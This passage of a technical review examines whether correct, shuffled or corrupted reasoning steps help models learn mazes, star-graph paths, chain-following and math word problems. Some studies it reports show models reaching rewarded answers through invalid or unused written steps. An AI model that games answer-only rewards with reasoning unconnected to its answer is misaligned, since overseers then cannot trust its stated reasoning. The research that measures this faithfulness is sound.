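None of the models trained on shuffled or swapped traces wrote a valid trace, but with 10 percent of the sentences shuffled, accuracy matched that of the model trained on correct traces. The content could still matter, because the scrambled block held useful values. In one solution from the model trained with 30 percent shuffled, two of the readable steps used the values 13 and 22 from the block, and both were correct for that problem. In another, the model took a wrong value from the block and the error carried through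 to the answer.

These models had to calculate the first few quantities without readable steps, which is relatively easy because those quantities depend on little else. As more of the solution was shuffled, the shuffling reached quantities that depend on long chains of earlier ones, and accuracy fell. With three-quarters or more of the sentences shuffled, the models often failed to stop writing on problems longer than those in training.

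On short problems, models could do without correct steps altogether. The model trained on correct traces answered every problem with up to 13 operations correctly. The others compare as follows:

| Operations | No trace | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 96.9% | 89.2% |
| 8 | 84.6% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 58.2% | 36.6% |
| 12 | 40.9% | 33.9% |

Judging from the model with no trace, a network of this size can do roughly six or seven operations well without writing out steps. A right answer to a short problem is therefore weak evidence that a model used its steps. At 15 or 20 operations, the model trained on correct traces very likely got most of its answers from what it wrote. It seems unlikely that correct traces also taught it a much better direct method, given how much retraining the multiplication models needed before they could work without their scratchpads.

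### Why swapped traces helped in mazes but not here

Swapped traces raised accuracy from 10 to 83 percent in mazes without loops, compared with training on plans alone, but they lowered it on these grade-school problems. The gap at 15 operations is only five points, which could be noise, but between 8 and 11 operations it is 16 to 22 points.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes changed the layout of a fixed grid, whereas longer word problems require more calculations in sequence. This difference helps explain why the swapped-trace models collapsed on long problems, but not why they did worse than models without traces on problems with eight operations, which were well within the training range.

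The form of the answer probably matters too. A maze plan lists every cell on the route, so even after a useless trace, the model can build each step of its answer on the last. The answer to a word problem is a single number, so after a useless trace, the model has to reach it without writing any correct intermediate result.

This explains how the maze models could succeed after a swapped trace, but not why they needed one, since the models trained on plans alone also wrote their routes cell by cell. The swapped traces may have taught general facts about grids. Swapped iGSM solutions offer similar practice, with correct sums modulo 23 and examples of what belongs to what. But the model trained without traces already solved every problem with up to four operations, so it had evidently learned those basics from the answers. Similarly, the pretrained model that Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned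 on mazes did no better with swapped traces than with plans alone.

If the model had nothing left to learn from swapped traces, training on them would do more harm than good, because it has to learn to predict text that it can't infer from the problem and then ignore that text when it answers. Puduppully and colleagues print two solutions from the swapped-trace model, one to a problem about fish bones and one to a problem about lizards in a zoo. In both, the model calculates the ingredients of canned peas and canned broth, gets zero at every step, and still gives the right answer to the actual question.

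## Path-finding where the revealed steps give away the next one

Correct steps helped with word problems and some mazes, but Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which such steps don't help at all. The training data contain no errors, the test problems are the same size as the training problems, and a simple method solves them. But models trained to write the correct path choose it no more often than they would by chance.

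### One choice and several lookups

The task uses a path-star graph, in which several arms of equal length leave a start node. The model reads a shuffled list of connections, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the arm that leads to the goal. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, gives an example with 12 arms leaving node 29, where the goal is node 2. Four of the arms are:

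```
29 → 12 → 6  → 59 → 2
29 → 46 → 55 → 23 → 52
29 → 25 → 26 → 47 → 9
29 → 17 → 38 → 58 → 34
```

The right answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. The numbers are random labels, so nothing about 12 marks it as the right first step. Working forward, the model would have to follow as many as 12 arms to their ends. Working backward is much easier, because only 59 leads to 2, only 6 leads to 59, and only 12 leads to 6.

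Under teacher forcing, the model learns to predict each node while it sees the correct nodes before it.

| Nodes in view | Node to predict | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 12 | Trace the arm back from 2 |
| 29, 12 | 6 | Find the connection that starts at 12 |
| 29, 12, 6 | 59 | Find the connection that starts at 6 |
| 29, 12, 6, 59 | 2 | Find the connection that starts at 59, or copy the goal |

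Only the first prediction requires planning. The model can predict the other nodes by lookup, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

A model that guesses the first node and looks up the rest has an average accuracy under teacher forcing of

$$\frac{1/12 + 1 + 1 + 1}{4} \approx 77\%.$$

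But it finds the right path only one time in 12, because a wrong first node takes it down the wrong arm. If each path had 20 nodes, it would predict individual nodes with 95 percent accuracy and still find the right path only one time in 12.

The first node is still a training target, so the model could in principle learn to plan from it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is hard because the model must make three lookups inside the network to get from 2 to 12, and one wrong lookup makes the result arbitrary. If each of l steps could be any of C operations, only one of the C^l combinations works, and the training signal doesn't favor combinations that are nearly right. The parity of a hidden set of bits is hard to learn for a similar reason. They argue, without a formal proof, that learning takes exponential time under certain assumptions, but acknowledge that those assumptions may not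 hold for the star. Every step in the star is the same lookup, so a learner biased toward repeating one operation would have only C options to try.

### Transformers and Mamba

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-Mini, a small transformer, from scratch and fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 Large. They also trained Mamba, which processes text through a running internal state instead of attention. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a single size. The table gives the percentage of new graphs on which the model got the whole path right. The node counts include the start.

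| Model | Training | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes | 20 arms, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Mini | Ordinary | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| | Path reversed | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| | No nodes revealed | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | Ordinary | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| | Path reversed | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
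| | No nodes revealed | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Mamba | Ordinary | 48.5 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| | Path reversed | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| | No nodes revealed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the models did about as well as picking an arm at random. With 20 arms, they struggled even to fit the training data.

Bachmann and Nagarajan then gave the trained models a random first node. Except on the 20-arm graphs, the models followed the arm starting at that node to its end at least 95 percent of the time, wherever the goal was. This test is much like changing a written carry in addition, and it shows that each node the models wrote depended on the one before. So a model can execute its written steps almost perfectly without learning to solve the problem. Accumulated small errors don't explain the failure, since GPT-Mini remained accurate on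 40-node paths once it had the right first node.

GPT-2 Large also did no better than chance when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained it to write only the first node. Training on the rest of the path therefore wasn't what kept the model from learning to choose that node, but it helped no more than outcome-only training does.

Reversing the path fixes the problem because the model can then start at the goal and find each node with a single lookup from the one before. The other remedy, teacherless training, replaces the revealed nodes with identical dummy tokens, so the model must predict the whole path from the graph. Models trained from scratch usually couldn't fit the training data this way, but GPT-2 Large learned most of the graphs. On the five-arm graph, its accuracy rose earlier for nodes closer to the goal, which suggests it learned to work backward.

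Addition shows a milder version of the same effect. On three-digit sums written in the usual order, GPT-Mini learned from fewer examples with teacherless training than with teacher forcing. Reversing the digits worked slightly better still. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the leading digits reveal something about the later ones, but they couldn't identify the shortcut as precisely as in the star.

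### Too much supervision

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure affects other tasks that require planning, such as writing a story whose ending explains its beginning. They didn't test this. Frydenlund considers the conjecture unfounded, or at least very limited, because small changes make the star learnable with ordinary next-token training.

Frydenlund trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 100 million newly generated graphs each, usually with five runs per setting. A run succeeded if the model got more than 95 percent of paths right. No run succeeded on the original task, even when the graphs had two arms of five nodes, so more data alone didn't help.

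Frydenlund attributes this to supervision adulteration, where extra information in the training data makes the targets too easy to teach the intended skill. Node 6 could be a useful target, because working back to it from 2 takes two of the three lookups needed to reach 12. But once the model is given 12, it can look up 6 directly and gets no practice at working backward. The revealed nodes therefore prevent the model from learning the task in parts.

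Several changes restore those parts. One is to mask some of the revealed nodes at random during training. If 12 is hidden, the model can't look up 6 from it and has to find 6 another way, such as by working back from the goal. Another is to let the goal be any node on the arm. Finding 12 then takes one lookup if the goal is 6 and two if it is 59. Training on arms of different lengths has a similar effect. Frydenlund also trained models on arms with side branches and tested them on plain stars. Another method trains the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the arm in order at each step, not just to predict the next token.

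The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

| Change to training | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 7 nodes | 5 arms, 7 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some revealed nodes masked | 60 | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Goal anywhere on the arm | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Arms of different lengths, up to the number shown | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Arms with side branches | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
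| All remaining nodes ranked | 100 | 80 | 100 | 60 |

Even when the goal moves or the length varies, the model can still use the lookup, because 12 is still in its input when it predicts 6. The models learned to choose the correct arm anyway. So training doesn't need to block the shortcut if it includes easier versions of the choice.

None of these methods scaled well. When each arm had nine nodes, masking worked in two of five runs with two arms and in no runs with more than two. Ranking did best, succeeding in every run with two or three arms of 12 nodes. It failed in every run with five arms of 12 nodes or three arms of 15, although these models were above chance when training stopped and might have improved with more training.

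Details unrelated to planning also mattered. Each position in a transformer can use only earlier text, so shuffling the list of connections forces the model to handle them in either order. When Frydenlund listed each arm's connections from the start outward, still mixed with those of other arms, ordinary training succeeded in every run with two arms of five or seven nodes. Moving the goal along five-node arms led to success in 16 of 20 runs, but in only three of 20 under conditions closer to the original, with a fixed training set, 100 possible labels and the question after the graph.

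Ordinary models can learn even the unmodified task. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the graph's description as well as the path, and these models learned to find the right arm. But the number of examples they needed rose steeply with the size of the graph, and models trained on the path alone needed far more.

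### Looking further ahead

More recent work supports Frydenlund's view that the shortcut is only part of the problem. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, but had them write one token at a time when tested. With 500,000 training graphs, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 percent on stars with two arms of five nodes. They also prove that, for a simplified two-layer transformer on a smaller star, the extra target teaches the first layer to attend to the goal and the second to find the node before it.

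They also tried binary trees, where the path forks at every node before the goal, so the previous node never determines the next one. Ordinary training began to work and improved with more data, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings. This doesn't show which of the two explanations for the star is right, because a tree also contains easier versions of its first choice, in the forks nearer the goal, which require less looking ahead.

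Predicting several tokens ahead also helps on some harder puzzles. On logic problems that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4 percent with ordinary training to 87.5 percent when the model predicted seven tokens ahead. On a number puzzle, it rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 percent. The method doesn't always solve star graphs either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens ahead failed on a star with five arms of length five, and only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens was perfect.

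Trainin and colleagues instead changed the order of writing by using diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order. These models filled in the path from the goal back to the start, so each node took only one lookup. They needed far fewer examples than ordinary models, but this advantage disappeared when both kinds had to name only the first node. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) also reports high accuracy for diffusion models on the star, but with large differences between runs.

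### Why a scratchpad differs

Teacher forcing leads to this kind of copying when an easy rule predicts most steps from the revealed text but doesn't lead to the answer when followed from the question alone. In the star graph, the rule leads to the answer only if the first node is correct, and the model has to choose that node before it has written anything that would help.

In an ordinary scratchpad, each step is also easy given the last, but so is the first step given the question. To add 47 and 58, the model starts with 7 + 8, which needs only two digits, and applying the same easy rule line by line produces the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan say their result is consistent with proofs that written steps make multi-step tasks learnable, because in their task the model must choose the first node before it can write the reversed path that the choice depends on.

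Frydenlund tested a scratchpad that supplies it. The model wrote the arm backward and then forward, and it succeeded in every run, including those with five arms of nine nodes. Frydenlund doesn't count this as learning to plan, since the model only does lookups. That objection is fair if the question is whether the network can plan internally, but a scratchpad is meant to replace one hard internal calculation with several easy written ones.

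Correct steps don't help if they are too large. In another of Frydenlund's scratchpads, the model listed every arm's first node together with its end node, skipping the nodes between. It learned to identify and sort the nodes at one end of the arms, but in most runs it could only guess which node at the other end belonged with each. The model learned the task in only four of 80 runs. It didn't have to choose an arm at this point, so the obstacle was following several connections without writing them down.

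In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many connections models can learn to follow internally. They trained each model on arms of a single length to name only the first node. A small transformer learned arms with three nodes after the start. It failed at four, the length of the shortest arms Bachmann and Nagarajan used. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning turned off and a few solved examples in the prompt, beat chance up to seven.

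These limits apply mainly to discovering the method. Models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never beat chance, but GPT-4o trained on shorter arms did so at eight. With the path written backward, models learned arms of 20 nodes in 20 training updates. When Xu and colleagues then gradually deleted the written steps, the small transformer could handle two arms of six nodes internally, twice the length it had learned from answers alone.

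The iGSM solutions also leave out the plan, yet Ye and colleagues' models learned to choose the right steps. Frydenlund's results suggest that this was because the models trained on problems of many sizes, so they could learn to plan on short problems before they had to plan on long ones.

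## Following a chain when only the final answer is rewarded

Following a single path to its end is easier than choosing the right arm of a star graph, because each step is one lookup. A model might therefore discover the steps without being shown them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small transformer can do this from answer rewards alone, provided that some of its training problems are short.

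Their input lists the connections of two separate chains of n points each, in any order, followed by a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write other points first, and its output ends as soon as it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that is the right end and 0 if it isn't. Here is an example with chains of five:

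```
chains:  7→3→9→1→4    2→10→6→8→5
input:   9→1  10→6  7→3  8→5  3→9  2→10  1→4  6→8   start: 7
```

A model that follows the chain looks up the connection that starts at 7 and writes 3. It then looks up the connection that starts at 3 and writes 9, and continues through 1 to 4, where the output ends and earns the reward. Less sensible outputs can earn it too:

| Output | What the model does | Reward |
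|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 1, 4 | Steps along the chain | 1 |
| 3, 7, 3, 9, 3, 9, 1, 4 | Wanders back and forth | 1 |
| 3, 8, 1, 4 | Jumps to the other chain and back | 1 |
| 3, 9, 6, 8, 5 | Jumps to the other chain and stays there | 0 |

### Why one forward pass isn't enough

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve every problem of this kind in one forward pass, unless a widely believed conjecture about circuits is false. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through in sequence. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, with the number of gates growing at most polynomially with input length. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, over any number of inputs. Such circuits can compute a transformer's forward pass because it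 has a fixed number of layers, provided the network's numbers have limited precision.

A second class, NC¹, allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but its gates take only two inputs each. One of the hardest problems in NC¹ is tracking five items through a long series of shuffles. If a ball is hidden under one of five cups, we can draw a point for each cup position after each shuffle and link it to the position where the next shuffle would move the ball. Finding the ball then means following a chain to its end. Ran-Milo and colleagues show, by a more general argument, that a fixed-depth circuit for the two-chain task would also solve the shuffling problem and every other problem in NC¹. The conjecture is that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰.

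The theorem rules out a perfect score but not a very good one. The proof shows only that the model must fail on at least one of the possible inputs, which caps its average reward at

$$1 - \frac{1}{(2n)!\cdot 2(n-1)}.$$

Even for chains of five, a cap of this form would be only one part in 29 million below a perfect score.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes problems on which fixed-depth circuits must sometimes fail from problems on which they can do no better than guessing. Its main example of the harder kind is a shuffling problem that uses the 60 rearrangements of five items reachable by an even number of swaps. Small transformers that wrote the running result after each shuffle solved this problem for series of up to 128 shuffles. Erasing what the models had written reduced their accuracy to chance, and did the same to models trained with reinforcement learning.

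The models that Ran-Milo and colleagues analyze write their steps for a simpler reason: they have only one layer. One layer can look up a connection from the current point, but it can't join two connections. It also can't read anything computed at an earlier position, only the token written there. So on any problem that takes more than one step, these models can't answer directly, and they can't use extra tokens to do computation that the tokens themselves don't record.

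### Why training settles on stepping

The reward doesn't depend on the length of the output. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that some weight settings make the model wander for arbitrarily many steps and still earn nearly full reward. Such a model mostly steps backward, sometimes steps forward and almost never changes chains, so it eventually reaches the correct end.

Training finds the efficient solution anyway, under the conditions of their theorem. The proof tracks the chances of a step forward, a step backward and a switch to the other chain. Call a move a long jump if it changes the distance to the end of a chain by at least two. If h is the chance that an output contains a long jump, then the chance of finishing at the right end is

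$$S = (1-h)\,\bar S + \tfrac{1}{2}h,$$

where S̄ is the chance of success without one. The half appears because the two chains are interchangeable after a long jump, so the model is equally likely to finish on either.

This formula suggests why training favors stepping along the chain. Each extra step is another chance to switch chains, so while switches are still possible, a model that takes the shortest path is more likely to reach the right end. The theorem therefore assumes that the untrained model sometimes switches chains. If it never did, it might already reach the right end by wandering, and the reward would not favor a shorter path.

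The formula also shows why short problems matter. Suppose for simplicity that a model steps forward with probability p and otherwise makes a long jump. If it starts k steps from the end, it succeeds with probability ½ + ½pᵏ. The table shows how much this probability increases when p rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

| Steps to the end | Success at p = 0.5 | Success at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
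| 4 | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| 11 | 50.02% | 50.18% |

On 11-step problems, getting better at taking the right step barely changes the reward, so the model gets almost no training signal. On one-step problems, the answer is the next point, so rewarding the answer works as well as labeling the step.

The theorem requires a fixed share c of the training problems to start within a constant number of steps of the end. The model then learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε from any point on the chain, in training time of order n²/(cε²). If every training problem instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain from the end, the model's behavior barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n. The positive result also excludes training problems of intermediate length, though Ran-Milo and colleagues think this only reflects their method of proof.

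Other assumptions are more substantial. Training adjusts only the attention weights, uses exact average gradients and starts from weights that treat all points alike. The attention is linear, without the usual softmax. The model can write only points, and never the same one twice in a row. It also starts out slightly more likely to step forward than backward. This initial bias stands in for pretraining, so the theorem describes how rewards strengthen a weak existing tendency.

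In their experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of these conditions. They started from tiny random weights, trained all of them and estimated gradients from sampled outputs, and the models still learned. By contrast, Abbe and colleagues proved that, on a related graph problem, room to write doesn't help a randomly initialized network trained only on answers. A plausible reason for the difference is that the one-step problems teach the lookup directly.

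### From four steps to eleven

Using chains of 12, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a model only on problems that started at most four steps from the end. They then tested it on problems of up to eight steps and on problems of up to 11. The model solved every test problem, always by stepping along the chain. A model trained on problems of all lengths did slightly worse, getting 99.3 percent of answers right and solving 94.2 percent of problems by stepping. About 5 percent of its outputs reached the right end some other way and still earned the reward, which depended only on the final answer.

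This is good evidence that the model learned the right step, but the extrapolation was easier than in most length tests. The input always listed 22 connections among 24 points, and the model had no position encoding, so longer problems didn't introduce unfamiliar positions. The output also ended automatically at the end of a chain, so the model never had to decide when to stop. By contrast, Abbe and colleagues' model, trained on gold walks of six steps, could learn to stop after six.

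The experiments are weaker evidence that training leads models to step along the chain rather than wander. Ran-Milo and colleagues limited the output to one token more than the number of points in a chain. If the limit also applied during training, it alone would have discouraged long wandering.

They also tested models on chains of five, using only problems that started at the beginning and so took four steps. Models did better on these when their training included shorter problems than when they trained only on the kind of problem in the test.

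### Equations for pretrained models

The same thing happened with pretrained models. Ran-Milo and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to find the value of one variable from a shuffled list of equations in 15 variables, such as "x₁₃ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1". All arithmetic was modulo 2, so every value was 0 or 1 and a guess would be right half the time. They rewarded only the right answer and the required format. The prompt asked the models to show their reasoning but gave no example of how.

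The table gives the percentage of right answers on problems whose longest chain of dependent equations had 14 steps.

| Steps in the training problems | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| 1–14 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| 1–9 | 91.6 | 98.6 |

Training only on the hardest problems left both models near chance, even though these were the problems in the test. To check whether the models just needed variety, Ran-Milo and colleagues compared two mixtures of three lengths each. Qwen reached 96.8 percent accuracy when trained on problems of 4, 9 and 14 steps, but 52.9 percent when trained on problems of 12, 13 and 14 steps. Training only on very simple problems also failed, although it had worked in the one-layer model.

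To see how Qwen was solving the problems, Ran-Milo and colleagues tested it on a version in which the relevant equations formed a single chain. They used GPT-5.1 to review 100 of Qwen's correct solutions. It classified 98 of them as tracing the chain back from the requested variable to a known value and then calculating forward.

GPT-5.1 was told to judge the procedure and not its correctness, so its judgments don't measure trace validity. The accuracy gives a rough idea, though. If a faulty solution gives the right bit half the time, 96.2 percent accuracy implies that about 8 percent of solutions were faulty. Ran-Milo and colleagues print two complete solutions, one from each model, and every value in them is correct.

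These models could presumably substitute numbers into equations before the reward training began. The rewards probably taught them to do it reliably over many steps, which is easier than discovering the procedure.

In another experiment, a model with 100 million parameters first learned from correct worked solutions to generated word problems with two to ten operations, then trained with GRPO on longer ones. The test used problems with 20 operations and scored them generously, counting a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts had the right answer. The model scored 84.8 percent after GRPO training on problems with 10 to 20 operations, 78.7 percent after training on 10 to 17, and 43.2 percent after training on 20 alone.

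### What gold steps add

Ran-Milo and colleagues didn't train a model on gold steps for the two-chain task, but we can work out the comparison in principle. A gold trace for an 11-step problem contains 11 lookups, and the model gets a separate training signal for each. The trace therefore provides practice that reward training can get only from short problems. Huang, Wen and colleagues' proof of length generalization relied on this kind of supervision, with training on chains of just one and two steps.

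Gold steps can also be useful when they are rare. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the parity of 50 random bits. A quarter of the examples included the running parity, and the rest gave only the answer. The models quickly learned to continue the long solutions correctly, but they never learned to compute the answer in one step. Even after about 10 million examples, when they always chose the most probable token, they gave the answer without the steps and were right half the time.

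The share of long examples needed to avoid this is about one-third, and a short calculation shows why. Let p be that share. A long solution starts with the value of the first bit. A short answer has the same value half the time. Once the model has written that value, the odds that a long solution is under way are p to (1 − p)/2. The most probable continuation is another step only if

$$p > \frac{1-p}{2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{3}.$$

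Rewards can push a model over this threshold. If a quarter of the examples are long, a model that samples its outputs at random writes a long solution a quarter of the time and gets it right. Its short answers are right half the time, so long solutions make up 40 percent of its correct outputs. If it trains only on the correct outputs, the odds of a long solution double each round, from 1:3 to 2:3 and then to 4:3. In the experiments, the models went from guessing to 100 percent accuracy almost immediately, and their outputs grew from one token to 50. This worked with GRPO and a reward for the final answer alone, although starting the rewards too early could produce long outputs that were still wrong.

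In this case, the model learned the procedure from the gold examples, and the rewards trained it to use that procedure. Writing steps earned no reward in itself, but the model was right more often when it wrote them. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a chain of linear models, although in that proof the reward checks every written step as well as the answer. They find similar behavior in models trained on multiplication and in Llama models trained on math benchmarks.

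### How much information an answer label carries

It may seem obvious that a label for each step is worth far more than one for the whole solution, since a wrong answer doesn't show where the mistake was. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the statistical advantage can be modest. They consider a learner with N recorded attempts at a task, each with H steps, who knows only the total score of each attempt. The learner searches a set 𝓡 of possible scoring rules for the one whose step scores best add up to the recorded totals. It can then use that rule to estimate how well a new strategy would score, with an error of at most the order of

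$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. C is the largest ratio between how often the new strategy takes some step in some situation and how often the recorded attempts did. Since H appears only as a power, the cost of having totals instead of step labels grows polynomially with the number of steps, not exponentially.

The result assumes that the true total is a sum of step scores and that 𝓡 contains the true scoring rule. It also needs C to be reasonably small, so the recorded attempts must include every step the new strategy might take, though not necessarily in the same order. This condition is mild if only the current point on a chain matters. But a language model's situation is normally the whole text so far, so the records would have to include a whole solution to include its last step, and C could be enormous.

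The theorem also doesn't address whether a practical training method can find the right rule. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of step labels in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that models trained to judge math solutions were better at picking a solution out of 500 when trained on step labels than on outcome labels, at every amount of data tested. The failure of reward training on long chains is also a problem with the training algorithm, since Ran-Milo and colleagues show that the gradients all but vanish even when the learner has exact averages, which have no sampling error.

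The guarantee also concerns only the total score, which matters more for the choice between gold steps and answer rewards. If the score depends only on the final answer, a wandering solution scores the same as a direct one with the same answer. A learner could therefore estimate these scores perfectly without learning anything about which intermediate steps are valid.

### Models with more than one layer

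A model with many layers can do some of the work without writing it down, which Ran-Milo and colleagues' one-layer model cannot. Their theorem shows that rewards favor written steps that follow the chain over written steps that wander, but it doesn't show that rewards favor written steps over calculation inside the network. In the maze experiments, rewarding answers made one model more accurate even as valid traces became rarer among its correct plans.

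The equation experiments don't settle this for larger models either. They cover one kind of problem and two models with about 3 billion parameters each, and Ran-Milo and colleagues didn't test whether changing a written value would change the answer to match. Such a model probably can't follow a 14-step chain internally, since much larger models could follow only a few connections in star graphs. But on problems with only two or three steps, the same model could get its reward without using what it writes.

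He and colleagues tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of math problems. Erasing the written reasoning before the answer lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points, so these models needed the text. The pattern was the same for models trained with GRPO on correct rewards and on random ones, which suggests that rewarding right answers did not cause this dependence. But shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy. By the time a model answers, it may only need to find the result somewhere in the text.

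## Corrupted worked solutions in pretrained language models

Most of the models that learned mazes, chains and iGSM problems started from random weights, so anything they could do came from the training under study. The language models people use are first trained on a large part of the web, including many worked mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of step and answer supervision in a pretrained language model.

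The study used a pretrained DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with human-written solutions. The researchers trained one copy of the model to imitate those solutions. For the other, they put five solved examples in the prompt, had the model write 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. They ran five rounds of this and kept the best model. Human raters then checked for wrong steps only in solutions with right answers, since wrong answers are easy to filter out.

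| Training | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, majority vote | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions | 41.1% | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | 36.4% | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then answer rewards | 35.0% | 20.2% | 12.1% |

Imitation and answer rewards did about equally well under majority voting, which takes the most common answer among 96 attempts, although the rewards needed only a few tokens of labeling per problem instead of a full solution. With a single attempt, the rewarded model did better. Its correct answers more often contained a wrong step, but the size of this gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If both raters have to find an error, 4.8 percent of correct answers contained a wrong step with imitation and 7.9 percent with rewards. If only one rater has to find an error, the figures are 18.0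 and 31.7 percent.

A step could also be wrong even when its arithmetic was correct. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The rewarded model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but explained the second step by writing that "there are 2 days in a day". A program that checked only the arithmetic would have accepted this solution.

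Answer labels can improve the steps indirectly. Uesato and colleagues trained a separate reward model to predict, after each step, whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps more often (85 percent) than with the answer labels used to train it (77 percent). They suspect this is because recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. When this model helped choose among the imitation model's 96 attempts, the share of right answers whose solutions contained a wrong step fell from 11.4 to 4.4 percent. They caution that wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in math, but may do so more often in other subjects.

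### What the model already knew

Before fine-tuning, the DeepMind model got 58.5 percent of the problems right with the five examples and a majority vote. It could already write many good solutions, so training with rewards only had to make them more common.

Prior knowledge confounds every experiment on pretrained models. Correct solutions may teach a model to solve problems, or they may only draw out what it learned in pretraining. If wrong solutions do little harm, the reason may be that the model had already learned to solve the problems correctly. A model that had to learn the subject from those solutions might do much worse.

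A low score before fine-tuning doesn't remove the confound. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining. Each version received 500 updates of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems. With rewards for right answers, a version pretrained on 34 billion tokens improved by 0.4 percentage points. The version from the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens, started at 2.5 percent and improved by 79.5 points on average. Both had the same rewards and number of updates, so the difference must come from what the model had learned in pretraining.

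Mao and colleagues also assigned rewards at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. This had little effect on OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. The model then goes through mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data with much more math. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5 percent, and four of eight runs ended between 59 and 77.5 percent. Random rewards lowered accuracy at some later points in mid-training. Still, a pretrained model can sometimes improve a great deal without learning anything from the reward about how to solve the problems.

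### One solution corrupted six ways

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, used a smaller model from the same family, OLMo-2-1B, to test how much the correctness of worked solutions matters when the model is later rewarded for correct answers. They collected 601 wrong solutions the model had written to GSM8K problems and sorted the errors into six common types. They then used a program to insert these types of error into correct solutions.

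In one problem, six students have both brown eyes and black hair. They make up half of the brown-eyed students, who make up two-thirds of the class. The question is how many students are in the class. Here is the calculation in its correct form and with each type of error:

```
correct             6*2 = 12           12*3/2 = 18             18
wrong result        6*2 = 10.41722     10.41722*3/2 = 15.626   15.626
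invented number     8*2 = 16           16*3/2 = 24             24
wrong operation     6*2 = 12           12*3*2 = 72             72
misplaced number    6*2 = 12           2*3/2 = 3               3
added step          6*2*6 = 72         72*3/2 = 108            108
forgotten step      6*2 = 12           12*3 = 36               36
```

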